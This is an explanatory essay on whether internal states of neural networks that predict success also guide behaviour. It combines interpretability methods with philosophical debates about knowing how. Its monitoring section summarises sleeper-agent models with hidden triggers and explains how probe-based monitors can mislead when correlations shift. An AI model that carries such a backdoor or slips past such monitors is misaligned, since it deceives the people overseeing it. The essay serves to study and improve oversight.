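# Whether internal representations in neural networks guide behaviour

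## A state that predicts success and a state that produces it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many simple numerical steps. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps. The people who build a network therefore know how it learned but rarely know what its intermediate results represent. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies these results, have repeatedly found patterns of numbers in them from which they can tell, before the network produces any output, what the right output is or whether the network's output will be right.

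Whether the pattern explains the network's success, or even guides its behaviour as a driver's view of the road guides the driving, depends partly on experiments and partly on how we define words such as "represent" and "guide". Philosophers have long asked a related question about what a person who knows how to swim has beyond a record of staying afloat.

### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, with each layer passing its results to the next. While the network processes an input, each unit holds one number, its activation, which depends on the activations of earlier units. The activations in a layer of 1,000 units form a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. An internal state is a pattern of activations across all or part of a layer.

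Transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, split a text into short pieces, or tokens, and keep a running list of activations for each one. A layer adds its results to the running list instead of replacing it, so that the state after layer ℓ is

h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + (what layer ℓ computes).

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a state may contain information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later step uses.

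A direction in activation space is a set of weights, one for each unit, and a state's position along the direction is the weighted sum of its activations. For example, in a layer of two units, the position of the state (2, 1) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Researchers work with directions because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, while a property such as a model's readiness to refuse a request sometimes corresponds fairly well to one direction.

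A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal states. If it succeeds on new inputs, the property is decodable. The most common kind, the linear probe, learns a direction and classifies each state by whether its projection onto that direction is above or below a threshold.

Unlike a probe, an intervention changes an internal state during processing, and the researcher observes the effect on the output. Ablation removes a state, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average. An interchange intervention replaces a state with the value it takes on a different input. Steering adds a chosen direction v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h to shift behaviour, so that h becomes h + αv.

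### A network with four units

A network small enough to check by hand shows how far these tools can come apart. Its task is to report a number a, which is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Each input also contains a second number b, again +1 or −1, which agrees with a 90% of the time. The network has four units:

- h1 equals a;
- h2 equals b;
- h3 equals a as well, but nothing later in the network depends on it;
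- g equals 1 on every input.

The output is the sign of g × h1. Since g is always 1, the output is always a, and the network never makes a mistake.

Suppose we train a separate probe to read a from each unit. The probe on h1 scores 100%, and so does the probe on h3, because the two units hold the same number. The probe on h2 scores 90%. The probe on g can do no better than chance (50%), because g is the same for every input. h1 and h3 each carry one bit of information about a, h2 carries about 0.53 bits, and g carries none.

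Interventions group the units differently. The last column of the table shows the result of an interchange intervention, which sets the unit to the value it has on an input where a and b both have the opposite sign from the original.

| Unit | Probe accuracy for a | Sign flipped | Set to zero | Value from an opposite input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 100% | output reverses | no answer | output reverses |
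| h2 | 90% | no change | no change | no change |
| h3 | 100% | no change | no change | no change |
| g | 50% | output reverses | no answer | no change |

A probe cannot tell h1 from h3, although only one of them produces the network's answers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on interchange interventions, makes the same point with another small network, built to contain information that a probe can read but that has no effect on the output. It concludes that probes cannot directly measure causal properties.

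The row for g shows how ablation can mislead. Setting g to zero makes the product zero, which has no sign, so every answer is destroyed. A researcher who ran only that test would put g in the same class as h1, even though g does not depend on whether a is +1 or −1. The interchange intervention shows the difference, because g has the same value on every input and swapping it changes nothing. Replacing each state with its average also separates them. The average of g is 1, so the network is unaffected, while the average of h1 is 0, so the answer is lost.

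An intervention that changes nothing can also mislead. Suppose the output were instead the sign of h1 + h3. Setting either unit to zero would leave every answer unchanged, because the other would still give the same sign. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that the network used neither. Barez and colleagues warn of this problem in trained networks, where such redundancy is common.

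### The same gap in trained networks

Trained networks can also contain unused copies like h3 in the invented four-unit network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, after training it to count simple black shapes until it made no errors on test images. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the state of a single patch with more than 90% accuracy. When Huang and Chang replaced that state with its value from an image with a different count, the network's answer did not change. The patch states had become copies of the answer that nothing downstream used.

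In the middle layers, probes did poorly at reading the count from the patches. Yet when Huang and Chang moved the state of one shape from a two-shape image into the matching place in a one-shape image, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. A state can therefore drive the output even when a probe finds little in it, a case missing from the toy example. The evidence comes from one small network and 20 pairs of images, and the two researchers call their account of the mechanism preliminary, but the mismatch exists whether or not that account is right.

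The division is less clean in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's states down into components from a learned list of 16,384 directions. They ranked the components by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes to each moved the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only twelve components were in the top hundred of both rankings.

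Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many Tiwari and colleagues removed. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. So the probe's direction mixed components that strongly affected the answers with components that had little effect. When the researchers chose the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%. It is also partly built in, because they chose the effective components partly by how sensitive the output was to them. The four-unit network shows why we should expect such a mixture. A linear probe with access to all four units scores 100% whether it puts its weight on h1, on h3 or on both, so its training does not favour the unit that produces the output.

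### Four claims about a state

The word "uses" in ordinary talk about networks can cover at least four claims.

The claim that a state predicts the right output describes a correlation. Both h1 and h3 predict the right output on every input, and h2 predicts it on nine inputs in ten.

A state causes the output if intervening on the state would change the output. This is true of both h1 and g. But g causes the output in the way that a battery causes a calculator's answers. The calculator needs the battery to give any answer, but the battery doesn't affect which answer it gives.

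A state may also cause the output because of what it represents. Of the four units, only h1 might do this. Setting h1 to its value on another input makes the output correct for that input, so the output depends on h1 through the information h1 carries. Representation usually also means that the state stands for something and can be wrong about it. If a fault sets h1 to −1 when a is +1, the network outputs −1, which would have been correct if a had been −1. A natural explanation of the mistake is that h1 misrepresented a.

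Finally, a state may guide behaviour, meaning that it directs the behaviour towards an outcome rather than just triggering or accompanying it. It is doubtful whether even h1 does this. If damage to the last step reversed every output, h1 would still equal a, every answer would be wrong, and nothing would change in response. A helmsman whose rudder suddenly worked backwards, by contrast, would see the boat turning the wrong way and push the tiller the other way. One may say that h1 guided the output while the network was intact, or that it never guided anything and was simply a link in a chain that happened to produce the right output.

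Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make some of the same distinctions across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. They separate four features of an internal state: it carries information, the information is relevant to the system's goals, the information is in a format that later processing could use, and the system actually uses it. The idle unit h3 has all of these features except the last. Baker and colleagues do not reserve the word "representation" for any one combination because, they argue, different research projects need different notions. They also observe that many researchers who measure only what can be decoded assume that the system probably uses it.

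Nobody seriously disputes that prediction and causation differ, and an experiment can in principle test whether a particular state does either, though the results are harder to interpret than the toy example suggests. But philosophers disagree about what a state must do to represent something. *Representation in large language models* (2025), for instance, discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's proposal that the system must use the information for its task and that the state must be able to misrepresent. The paper rejects the second requirement. Philosophers disagree more widely about guidance, and about whether it involves anything more than causing the output through a representation.

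### Monitoring and correction

These distinctions have practical consequences for anyone who watches a model's internal states for signs of trouble or changes them to put trouble right.

An internal state that predicts bad behaviour may be enough to warn of it, even if nobody knows whether the state causes the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a date of 2024 in the prompt. The experimenters found a direction by taking the difference between the model's average internal states on a few contrasting prompts, such as a yes and a no to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. Position along this direction separated inputs with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, although the experimenters had used no examples of the trigger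 or the bad behaviour to find the direction.

However, such a monitor is reliable only while the correlation behind it holds. A monitor attached to h2 is right 90% of the time, but it may be no better than guessing on inputs where b no longer tracks a. A monitor attached to h3 can also mislead, though it seems safer. If further training changes h1 to −a but leaves h3 unchanged, the monitor will still find the correct answer inside the network, and an operator who takes this as a sign that the output is correct will be wrong every time.

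Correcting an answer requires more than predicting whether it will be right. Overwriting h3 does nothing, and tampering with g breaks the network. Steering h1 by adding 3 to it gives the operator control of the output, but the output becomes +1 on every input and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. To repair a wrong answer, one has to put the right value in the right place, which requires knowing what the state represents as well as that it has an effect.

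Lie detection depends on representation most directly. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that lying is usually defined as asserting something one does not believe. On the view they report, a probe that can tell from a model's states whether a statement is true has found a belief only if the state also drives behaviour that fits its content. If the state is like h3, the model contains information about whether the statement is true, but there is no evidence that it believed one thing and said another.

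Guidance matters most in untested conditions. An operator who knows that a state has produced correct outputs so far would like to know whether it will keep doing so if the inputs change, the task shifts slightly or a later part of the network fails. The state h1 will keep producing correct outputs as long as everything after it stays the same.

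## What knowing how is supposed to explain

A clumsy person trips by accident, and a clown makes the same movements on purpose. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who started the modern debate about know-how in the 1940s, observed that only the clown's tumble shows know-how. We can explain the clown's success by saying that she knows how to tumble, but philosophers disagree about what such an explanation refers to.

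Intellectualists think that knowing how to do something is knowledge of facts, like knowing that Turin is in Italy. Anti-intellectualists think it is something else, such as an ability or a skill. The dispute is relevant to neural networks because an internal state that carries the right answer resembles a known fact, and in both cases we can ask what else success requires.

### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that people act intelligently by first considering the relevant truths. Considering truths is itself something people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, nobody could ever begin.

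Scholars disagree about how to reconstruct the argument. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has three premises:

1. Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some fact.
3. To use knowledge of a fact, one must contemplate the fact.

Suppose a cook makes a pie. She uses her knowledge of how to make it (premise 1), this is knowledge of a fact (premise 2), and she contemplates that fact (premise 3). But contemplating is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate the fact. That is knowledge of a second fact, which she must also contemplate, and so on without end. Since cooks do make pies, at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected premise 2, which is intellectualism.

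Intellectualists reject premises 1 and 3. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, following Carl Ginet, replied that premise 1 holds only for intentional actions, since a clumsy person uses no know-how in falling over. The regress then stops as soon as someone contemplates a fact without intending to. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she does not set out to contemplate that fact. Ginet also attacked premise 3. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically, and so acts on the knowledge that this opens the door without putting it into words, even silently. Alva Noë objected that people might contemplate such facts intentionally but unconsciously. Yuri Cath answered that we have no reason to think they always do.

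A second version of the regress argument assumes only that using knowledge of a fact requires separate knowledge of how to use it, not that it requires contemplating the fact. Intellectualists reply that using knowledge may be more like a reflex than an action. They add that if using a known fact required further know-how, using know-how would seem to require it too, and Ryle's account would face the same regress.

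Ryle adapted another argument from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Ryle thought that more truths of this kind would not help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference. Small's *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* opens with a remark in which Ryle calls applying a rule an exercise of intelligence but denies that it is "a process of considering propositions".

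The idle unit h3 in the four-unit network is a similar case, because adding a hundred more copies of it would not have changed the output.

Intellectualists may reply that the student does not really understand the word "if", or does not grasp the rule in a practical way. Either way, they concede that storing a truth is not enough, and that knowing it includes being ready to use it. Ryle's argument therefore counts heavily against the version of intellectualism in which known facts go unused until a further act of thought retrieves them, but it does not refute intellectualism in general.

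### Knowing a way to swim

Stanley and Williamson gave the best-known modern account of knowing how in 2001. On their view, a person knows how to do something if there is some way of doing it that she knows to be a way for her to do it. For example, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know that a certain way of steering, pedalling and balancing is a way to ride one.

The standard counterexample involves a beginner at a swimming pool whose instructor points to a swimmer and says truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She believes him and so knows, of a way to swim, that it is a way for her to swim. But she might drown if someone threw her into the pool.

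Many intellectualists answer that one can know the same fact under different "modes of presentation". A reader may know that Mark Twain wrote novels without knowing that Samuel Clemens did, although they are the same man. Similarly, the beginner thinks of the stroke as "what that person is doing", while the swimmer thinks of it in a practical way, as something to carry out. On this view, knowing how is knowing a fact under a practical mode of presentation.

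Critics, including Stephen Schiffer and John Koethe, find the notion obscure. Koethe worries that it tacitly assumes know-how. If thinking of a stroke practically just means thinking of it the way people who know how to swim do, the account doesn't explain what knowing how to swim is.

Stanley later tried to do without practical modes. He suggested that the instructor's "could" may mean that the beginner could swim that way after training, whereas know-how requires knowing that she can do so in her present physical state. Ephraim Glick's example challenges this reply. A skilled swimmer loses her memory of how to swim, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown if she got into the water.

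The example suggests that intellectualists do need practical modes of presentation or something like them, and Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the notion precise by comparing them to computer programs. Koethe's worry also arises for networks. Saying that a network has the answer "in a usable form" explains its success only if we can identify that form without first checking whether the network succeeds.

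### A true belief about the means

In *Know-How, Action, and Luck*, Pavese defends the more limited claim that know-how explains success only if it involves a belief about how to succeed that is true, and not merely by luck. She does not argue there that know-how is nothing but knowledge of facts.

The argument for the belief has four steps:

1. Someone who knows how to do something has the ability to do it intentionally, at least in favourable conditions.
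2. To do something intentionally, one must have a belief about the means. On Alvin Goldman's theory of action, for example, people act intentionally when a plan causes their action, and the plan includes beliefs about which simpler acts will achieve the goal.
3. To explain success and not just the attempt, the belief must be true. Alice's belief that the pedal stops the car explains why she presses it, whether or not she is right. It helps to explain why the car stops only if she is right.
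4. So know-how requires a true belief about the means, or at least the ability to form one when the time comes.

A baseball player who fails to hit the ball nineteen times out of twenty may still hit it intentionally the one time he succeeds. He doesn't have to believe that he will succeed, only that swinging this way is likely enough to work, and how likely is enough depends on the task.

The weaker option in step 4 allows for a babysitter who knows how to deal with all sorts of children but has no detailed plan for each. Pavese favours the stronger option, that the person has the belief all along. When a tennis teacher tells a player that she is holding the racket wrongly, the player's know-how improves, and the natural explanation is that she has corrected a belief.

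Kieran Setiya's case of the healed patient directly challenges step 2. A woman's paralysed arm has healed, but she does not believe it has. She tries to clench her fist anyway, and it closes. Setiya holds that she clenched it intentionally. Clenching a fist is a basic action, one that people perform without doing something else as a means to it. The only belief about means she could have is that intending to clench her fist will make it close, and she does not believe that. If people know how to perform the basic actions they perform intentionally, she knows how to clench her fist even though she lacks that belief.

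Pavese replies that the woman did not clench her fist intentionally. She argues that intending to do something and succeeding are not enough for doing it intentionally. If Fred guesses the ten-digit code that shuts down a failing nuclear reactor, he means to shut it down and does, but his success is too lucky to be intentional. This will not persuade Setiya, who thinks that Fred shuts it down intentionally. Pavese also replies that basic actions are those from which people can build plans, and someone who does not believe she can clench her fist once cannot plan to clench it twice.

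Pavese (2021) later suggested in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility* that the patient does know something relevant, namely that she might succeed by intending to. This fits with her trying. But nearly everyone who tries anything believes they might succeed, and this belief is much weaker than the belief that success is sufficiently likely. The patient's success seems to depend far more on her healed arm than on such a weak belief.

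### Success by luck

Even if know-how involves a true belief, it might still fall short of knowledge, because a belief can be true by luck. In one of Edmund Gettier's classic examples from 1963, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and well supported, but he does not know it to be true. Philosophers call such beliefs "Gettiered".

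Pavese thinks the same kind of luck prevents success from being intentional. She borrows an example in which a woman plants a bomb in her uncle's house and presses the button on a remote control. A security satellite intercepts the signal and sends the uncle a warning, which happens to be on a frequency that detonates the bomb. The woman correctly believed, with good reason, that pressing the button would set off the bomb, but most philosophers would deny that she killed her uncle intentionally.

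In another example, nothing interferes with the action. Daniel is told to stop at any barn along a road where, unknown to him, most of the barns are fake. He drives past the first because it offers too little shade and stops at the second, which happens to be real. Pavese concludes that Daniel did not stop at a barn intentionally, and that this is because acting intentionally requires knowledge.

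She also argues more generally that a belief, which can be false, is enough to explain an attempt, because people can attempt something and fail. But nobody can intentionally succeed without succeeding, so she concludes that explaining intentional success requires a state that cannot be false, such as knowledge. That conclusion is open to doubt, because a true belief together with favourable circumstances can also explain a success, even though the belief could have been false. The argument therefore rests heavily on the examples.

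Cath's example of the lucky light bulb supports the opposite conclusion. Charlie has never seen the end of a light bulb or the inside of a fitting, so he looks up how to change a bulb in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. The author deliberately filled the book with wrong instructions, but a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs in a single copy with random text that happens to give accurate instructions. Charlie reads that copy and understands it. Cath finds it intuitive that Charlie now knows how to change a light bulb, although his justified belief is true only by luck and so isn't knowledge. Cath concludes that intellectualists should identify know-how with true belief that may fall short of knowledge.

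Pavese concludes that intuitions about cases like this one do not clearly favour either side. She notes that it sounds contradictory to claim that Charlie knows how to change the bulb but doesn't know that he has to unscrew the old one. Intuitions also shift when the stakes rise. If a surgeon by luck picked the one reliable textbook out of hundreds and mastered its instructions for a very dangerous operation, we would hesitate to say that she knew how to perform it.

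Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, tested the intuitions of non-philosophers. In their first study, they analysed answers from 478 American participants, each of whom read one of three stories in either a lucky or an ordinary version. In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague has been promoted. In the lucky version, he wrongly believes that Ed got the promotion and that a certain email address is Ed's. Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so his message to "Our New Supervisor" reaches the right person. In the ordinary version, he is right about both. Participants rated three statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree).

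| Statement about the agent | Ordinary version (mean) | Lucky version (mean) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the relevant fact | 33.4 | −13.6 | 47.1 |
| Knows how to do it | 40.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Did it intentionally | 43.1 | −9.8 | 52.9 |

These large effects count against the claim that ordinary people think this kind of luck doesn't affect know-how. But luck lowered the ratings for know-how least, and the average in the lucky version stayed just above neutral. Answers in that version varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so participants were far from agreeing that the agent lacked know-how.

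Pavese and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect on intentional action went first through judgements about factual knowledge and then through judgements about know-how. This route accounted for about 11 of the 53 points, and most of the effect went through neither judgement. Participants answered the three questions on the same page and in the same order, so their earlier answers may have influenced the later ones.

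Alvin's luck also differs from Charlie's. Alvin's success is fragile because it depends on two errors cancelling out, and if he next tried to email Ed, the message would go to Susan. Charlie was lucky only in how he came by his instructions, which will work on other bulbs too. One could therefore accept the experimental result and still agree with Cath about the light bulb.

### Tree rings

A performance can be intelligent without being intentional. A driver may remember to check her blind spot before reversing without having decided to remember. Brian Weatherson used this point to revive Ryle's regress in 2017. If every intelligent performance manifests know-how, whether or not it is intentional, and know-how is knowledge of a fact, then the driver manifests such knowledge when she checks. But she may also manifest that knowledge intelligently, for instance by acting on the one rule that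 suits the situation rather than another she knows. Doing so then requires more know-how, which is knowledge of another fact, and the regress starts again. Intellectualists can no longer stop it by pointing out that using knowledge need not be an intentional act.

They can reply that "manifest" has two senses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It can mean that the knowledge guides the performance, or that the performance is evidence of the knowledge. A tree's rings are evidence of its age, for example, although its age does not guide them. The regress arises only with the first sense. If checking the blind spot is merely evidence that the driver knows how to drive, nothing further has to guide how it provides that evidence.

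This distinction is the closest in the debate to the one between a state that predicts success and a state that guides behaviour. Observers infer a driver's knowledge from her behaviour, whereas researchers use a probe to predict a network's behaviour from its internal state. But in both cases, one thing can be excellent evidence of another even if neither guides the other.

The example also shows that guidance differs from causation. A tree's growth in successive years produces its rings, so the rings are causally related to its age, not just correlated with it. Halting its growth for ten years would leave it with fewer rings. But nothing in the tree directs its growth towards the right number of rings.

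Even with this reply, knowledge must guide some intelligent performances in order to explain them, and the regress still threatens in those cases. To stop it, the intellectualist has to say that at some point knowledge guides action directly, without further knowledge of how to apply it. That is plausible, but it leaves open what guidance is.

### What each view would look for in a network

A follower of Ryle would look first at the network's performance. Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, argues that we check whether someone knows how to speak Italian by talking to her in Italian, without requiring her to state the rules of grammar. Neural networks classify images and translate texts as well as people do, or nearly as well, and they play Go better. He concludes that they provide know-how, even though nobody understands their inner workings in detail.

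By this test, the four-unit network knows how to report the number a. It would no longer know how to do this if damage reversed its last step, because an internal state matters only for what it contributes to performance.

Gillies notes that changing a few pixels in a photograph of an elephant, too few for a person to notice, can lead a network to classify it as a car. He treats such errors as a reason for caution in some uses, but not for denying that networks have know-how.

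He does deny that they generally provide what he calls knowledge with a rationale, which comes with an explanation that supports it and shows its limits. In an example he borrows from Leibniz, every people known to the ancient Greeks and Romans had seen day turn to night within twenty-four hours, but this rule fails in the far north. Astronomy explains both the rule and the exception, whereas a record of past successes, however long, does not include the exception.

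In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) also start from abilities. They credit large language models, which are networks trained on text, with "instrumental knowledge", defined by a set of abilities. They then ask how far this knowledge includes structured models of the world like those that cognitive scientists attribute to people. To answer that, a researcher has to look beyond the network's performance for an internal state that reflects how things in the world are related.

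In *LLMs don't know anything*, a published reply, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. If that is right, finding a world model inside the network would not be enough to show knowledge, because there would be no agent to have it.

Piccinini and Hetherington (2024), in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, reverse intellectualism. They hold that a person knows a fact by knowing how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact, use the representation to guide action when needed, and store traces of it. The person must also have exercised this know-how. They adopt a standard from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, by which a conventional computer knows that certain operations are the ones to perform, because it fetches stored instructions and executes them. A system whose operations are built in, or that has wired itself to perform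 them, only knows how to perform them. They write mainly about brains, where neuroscientists have found no such stored instructions and where learning changes the circuits that do the computing.

Training likewise changes the numbers that control an artificial network's own steps, so by the same standard most of what it learns would be know-how. To find knowledge of facts in the network, one would look for a state that carries information about something and guides action with respect to that thing. For Piccinini and Hetherington, a brain state is shown to guide behaviour if removing it impairs behaviour towards what it represents, or if inducing it affects that behaviour. The corresponding tests in a network are ablation and steering. Guidance in this sense is close to causing behaviour through a representation, and it does not require the system to detect when its behaviour goes wrong.

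An intellectualist who accepted Pavese's conditions would require a more specific kind of state, one that represents a way of doing the task as likely to succeed, is true for reasons other than luck, and produces the behaviour. Unit h1 does not qualify because it carries information about the input but not about how to report it. A state that predicts whether a language model's answer will be correct comes closer because it concerns the chance of success, but it would also have to link that chance to a particular way of answering.

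The condition about luck would rule out more cases. Suppose a network gave b as its answer instead of a. The answer would be right nine times out of ten, but only because b happened to agree with a, much as Daniel stopped at a real barn because it happened to have more shade.

In the July 2026 conference paper *Knowing How in the Age of Machines*, Lavagnoli Gonzalez asks whether such systems have genuine practical knowledge or mere "rote skills". She proposes that their opacity fits Ryle's view well, since he thought people often know how to do things without being able to state the rules. But people cannot always explain their habits either, so the systems' opacity doesn't settle whether their skills are merely rote.

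Ryle contrasted skills with habits, a contrast Hertzberg (2023) examines in *Acting automatically*. For Ryle, someone acting from habit repeats what she did before, while someone exercising a skill adjusts what she does to the case at hand. The two can look the same on familiar inputs, and then we can tell them apart only when the circumstances change.

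## The test of counterfactual success

In *Success and Knowledge-How* (2003), the philosopher Katherine Hawley proposed that someone who knows how to do a task would succeed at it if they tried in the relevant circumstances, and that their success would have warrant. In theories of factual knowledge, warrant is whatever makes a true belief more than a lucky guess. Hawley gave success the role that true belief has in those theories, but did not commit to a view of what its warrant consists in.

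Whether someone would succeed if she tried is a counterfactual question, about circumstances that may never arise. A motorist who has never changed a wheel may still know how, because it can be true that she would succeed if she tried.

### The pianist and the ski instructor

Stanley and Williamson argued that know-how is not an ability, because a master pianist who loses both arms in an accident still knows how to play the piano but has lost the ability. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, describes a common reply that draws on Hawley. The pianist would still succeed if she tried in normal circumstances, where she has arms. She would fail without arms, but she never knew how to play without them, so she lost no know-how in the accident.

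John Williams (2008), in *Propositional Knowledge and Know-How*, discusses a champion cyclist who loses a leg. He would still ride well if he had both legs, so he still knows how to ride. But if six months of convalescence also ruin his coordination, he would fall off even with two legs, and Williams concludes that he may no longer know how to ride. When we imagine the cyclist trying, we give him back his leg but not his coordination, so the test needs a boundary between the person and the circumstances.

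We need to draw this boundary for networks too. Damage that reverses the last step of the four-unit network destroys its know-how if we count that step as part of the network, but not if we count it as a circumstance, like the pianist's arms.

The ski instructor is a harder case for the test. He has taught complex stunts for twenty years and his students have won medals, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. He has no injury that the test could discount. Pavese replies that the instructor knows how one could perform the stunts, but not how to perform them himself, and that only the second kind of know-how requires the ability. This is plausible, but it limits what the test covers. A language model that explained long multiplication correctly but got the products wrong would be in the instructor's position. It would fail the test for multiplying, though it might pass one for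 teaching people to multiply.

### How much success is enough

Even a good cyclist sometimes falls off. Ludușan (2020), in *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success*, examines two ways Hawley thought the account could allow for this. One is to narrow the circumstances until success is certain. A baker knows how to make bread when she has the ingredients, she is concentrating, the oven does not break down halfway, and so on. This comes close to saying that she succeeds whenever she succeeds. Hawley thought this circularity was harmless, partly because know-how also requires warrant. Ludușan objects that narrowing the circumstances this way makes failure impossible, although even experts sometimes fail.

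The other way is to require only that the person would usually succeed. But "usually" is too strict for a task like batting, where even a player who knows how to bat may miss most of the time. Hawley suggested that competent performers might set the standard.

We can write the test as an average. Let C be the set of relevant circumstances, and give each circumstance c in it a weight w(c), with the weights adding up to 1. The score is

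S = Σ<sub>c</sub> w(c) × P(success | tries, c),

where P(success | tries, c) is the probability of success in c, given that the person or system tries. It passes if S is at least some threshold θ.

Suppose a baker always succeeds in an ordinary kitchen but only half the time at high altitude, where dough rises differently. If high altitude has a tenth of the weight, her score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If it has half the weight, her score is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.9, the same baker knows how to bake bread on the first weighting but not on the second.

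AI researchers use similar definitions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by a model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts. The average must stay well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly.

Ludușan proposes replacing "usually" with a statistical test. His example is an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose colleague Muriel Bristol claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher designed a test in which she had to pick out four cups prepared the same way from eight, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone guessing would have a 1/70 chance, or about 1.4%, of getting all four right. Social scientists usually treat a probability below 5% as good evidence that the person was not guessing.

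However, a system can beat chance and still be bad at a task. Someone who answers 5,200 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions correctly almost certainly has some advantage over a coin, since a coin would do that well less than once in 10,000 such tests. But she is still wrong 48% of the time. Ludușan therefore adds a measure of the size of the advantage, and suggests that ability comes in degrees. That is reasonable, but someone still has to choose how large an advantage counts as being able to do the task.

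### Susie and the cigarette box

Hawley's own example shows that no threshold is high enough. Susie likes to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking annoys him. In fact, he is annoyed by the way she taps on her cigarette box whenever she smokes. Each time she tries to annoy Joe, she lights a cigarette, taps the box and succeeds. Her score is 1, yet Hawley thinks she does not know how to annoy Joe, perhaps because she misunderstands the situation.

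Pavese explains the case by saying that Susie lacks a true belief about the means. Other intellectualists have used such cases, in which someone has a reliable ability but seems to lack know-how, to argue against the view that know-how is an ability, as Carter and Czarnecki describe in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*.

Williams tries to explain Susie's failure without requiring her to have a belief. He proposes that a person's success must come from a reliable method, one that works more often than not in a wide variety of circumstances. Susie's method is unreliable if we describe it as smoking, because it would fail when she had cigarettes but no box. It is reliable if we describe it as smoking cigarettes from a box that she taps. Williams suggests that we normally use the person's own description, which here is "smoking".

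He concedes that others will describe the method by what Susie actually does. They can say that she knows how to annoy Joe but doesn't know how she does it, like an expert who can tell the sex of day-old chicks but can't explain how. His preferred answer is also hard to apply to a network that classifies images, because the network gives no description of its method.

Testing Susie in a wider set of circumstances can reveal that she doesn't understand what annoys Joe. Suppose that on half the occasions someone hands her a loose cigarette and she has no box. She smokes it, Joe stays calm, and her score falls to 0.5. If she understood what annoyed him, she would tap the cigarette on something else, and if that annoyed him too, her score would stay at 1. The two versions of Susie do equally well on ordinary occasions and differ only when smoking no longer goes together with tapping.

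Wider circumstances do not settle every case. In Williams's version of another Hawley example, Sally misreads a book that gives bad advice about surviving floods, so she makes swimming motions when an avalanche hits her. Swimming motions are a good way to survive avalanches, so she would survive other avalanches too. Williams denies that Sally knows how to survive avalanches, because she is not entitled to believe that her method will work. But Sally resembles Charlie, whose misprinted manual happened to give the right instructions for changing a light bulb. Anyone who agrees with Cath that Charlie knows how to change a bulb has reason to think that Sally knows how to survive an avalanche.

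### Who decides which circumstances count

Hawley and Williams hold that the relevant circumstances depend on the conversation. Making legal moves may count as playing chess when we are teaching small children, but not in a chess club. Whether a climber can tie a particular knot in mittens may matter on Everest but not elsewhere. Two people can therefore agree about everything a climber would do and still disagree about whether she knows how to tie the knot, because they have different circumstances in mind.

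The intended use of a network often determines which inputs a test should include. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of a model that will mostly be used to sort reviews of romantic comedies into positive and negative. A good test of it would include a high proportion of such reviews. A score from that test might be weak evidence of how well the model sorts reviews of documentaries.

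John Bengson and Marc Moffett argue that someone can know how to do something without being able to succeed at it in any normal circumstances. In their example, Louis is a competent mathematician who knows a method for finding any digit of π, so he seems to know how to find the 10<sup>46</sup>th digit. But he could not find it in a human lifetime, or in any circumstances we would call normal.

Ludușan replies that the relevant task is to find digits within human reach, which Louis can do. We say that people know how to multiply, although nobody could multiply two numbers with 10<sup>46</sup> digits each. The reply fits how we talk, but it excludes the circumstances in which Louis would fail, so the test gives the right result partly because we already knew what the result should be.

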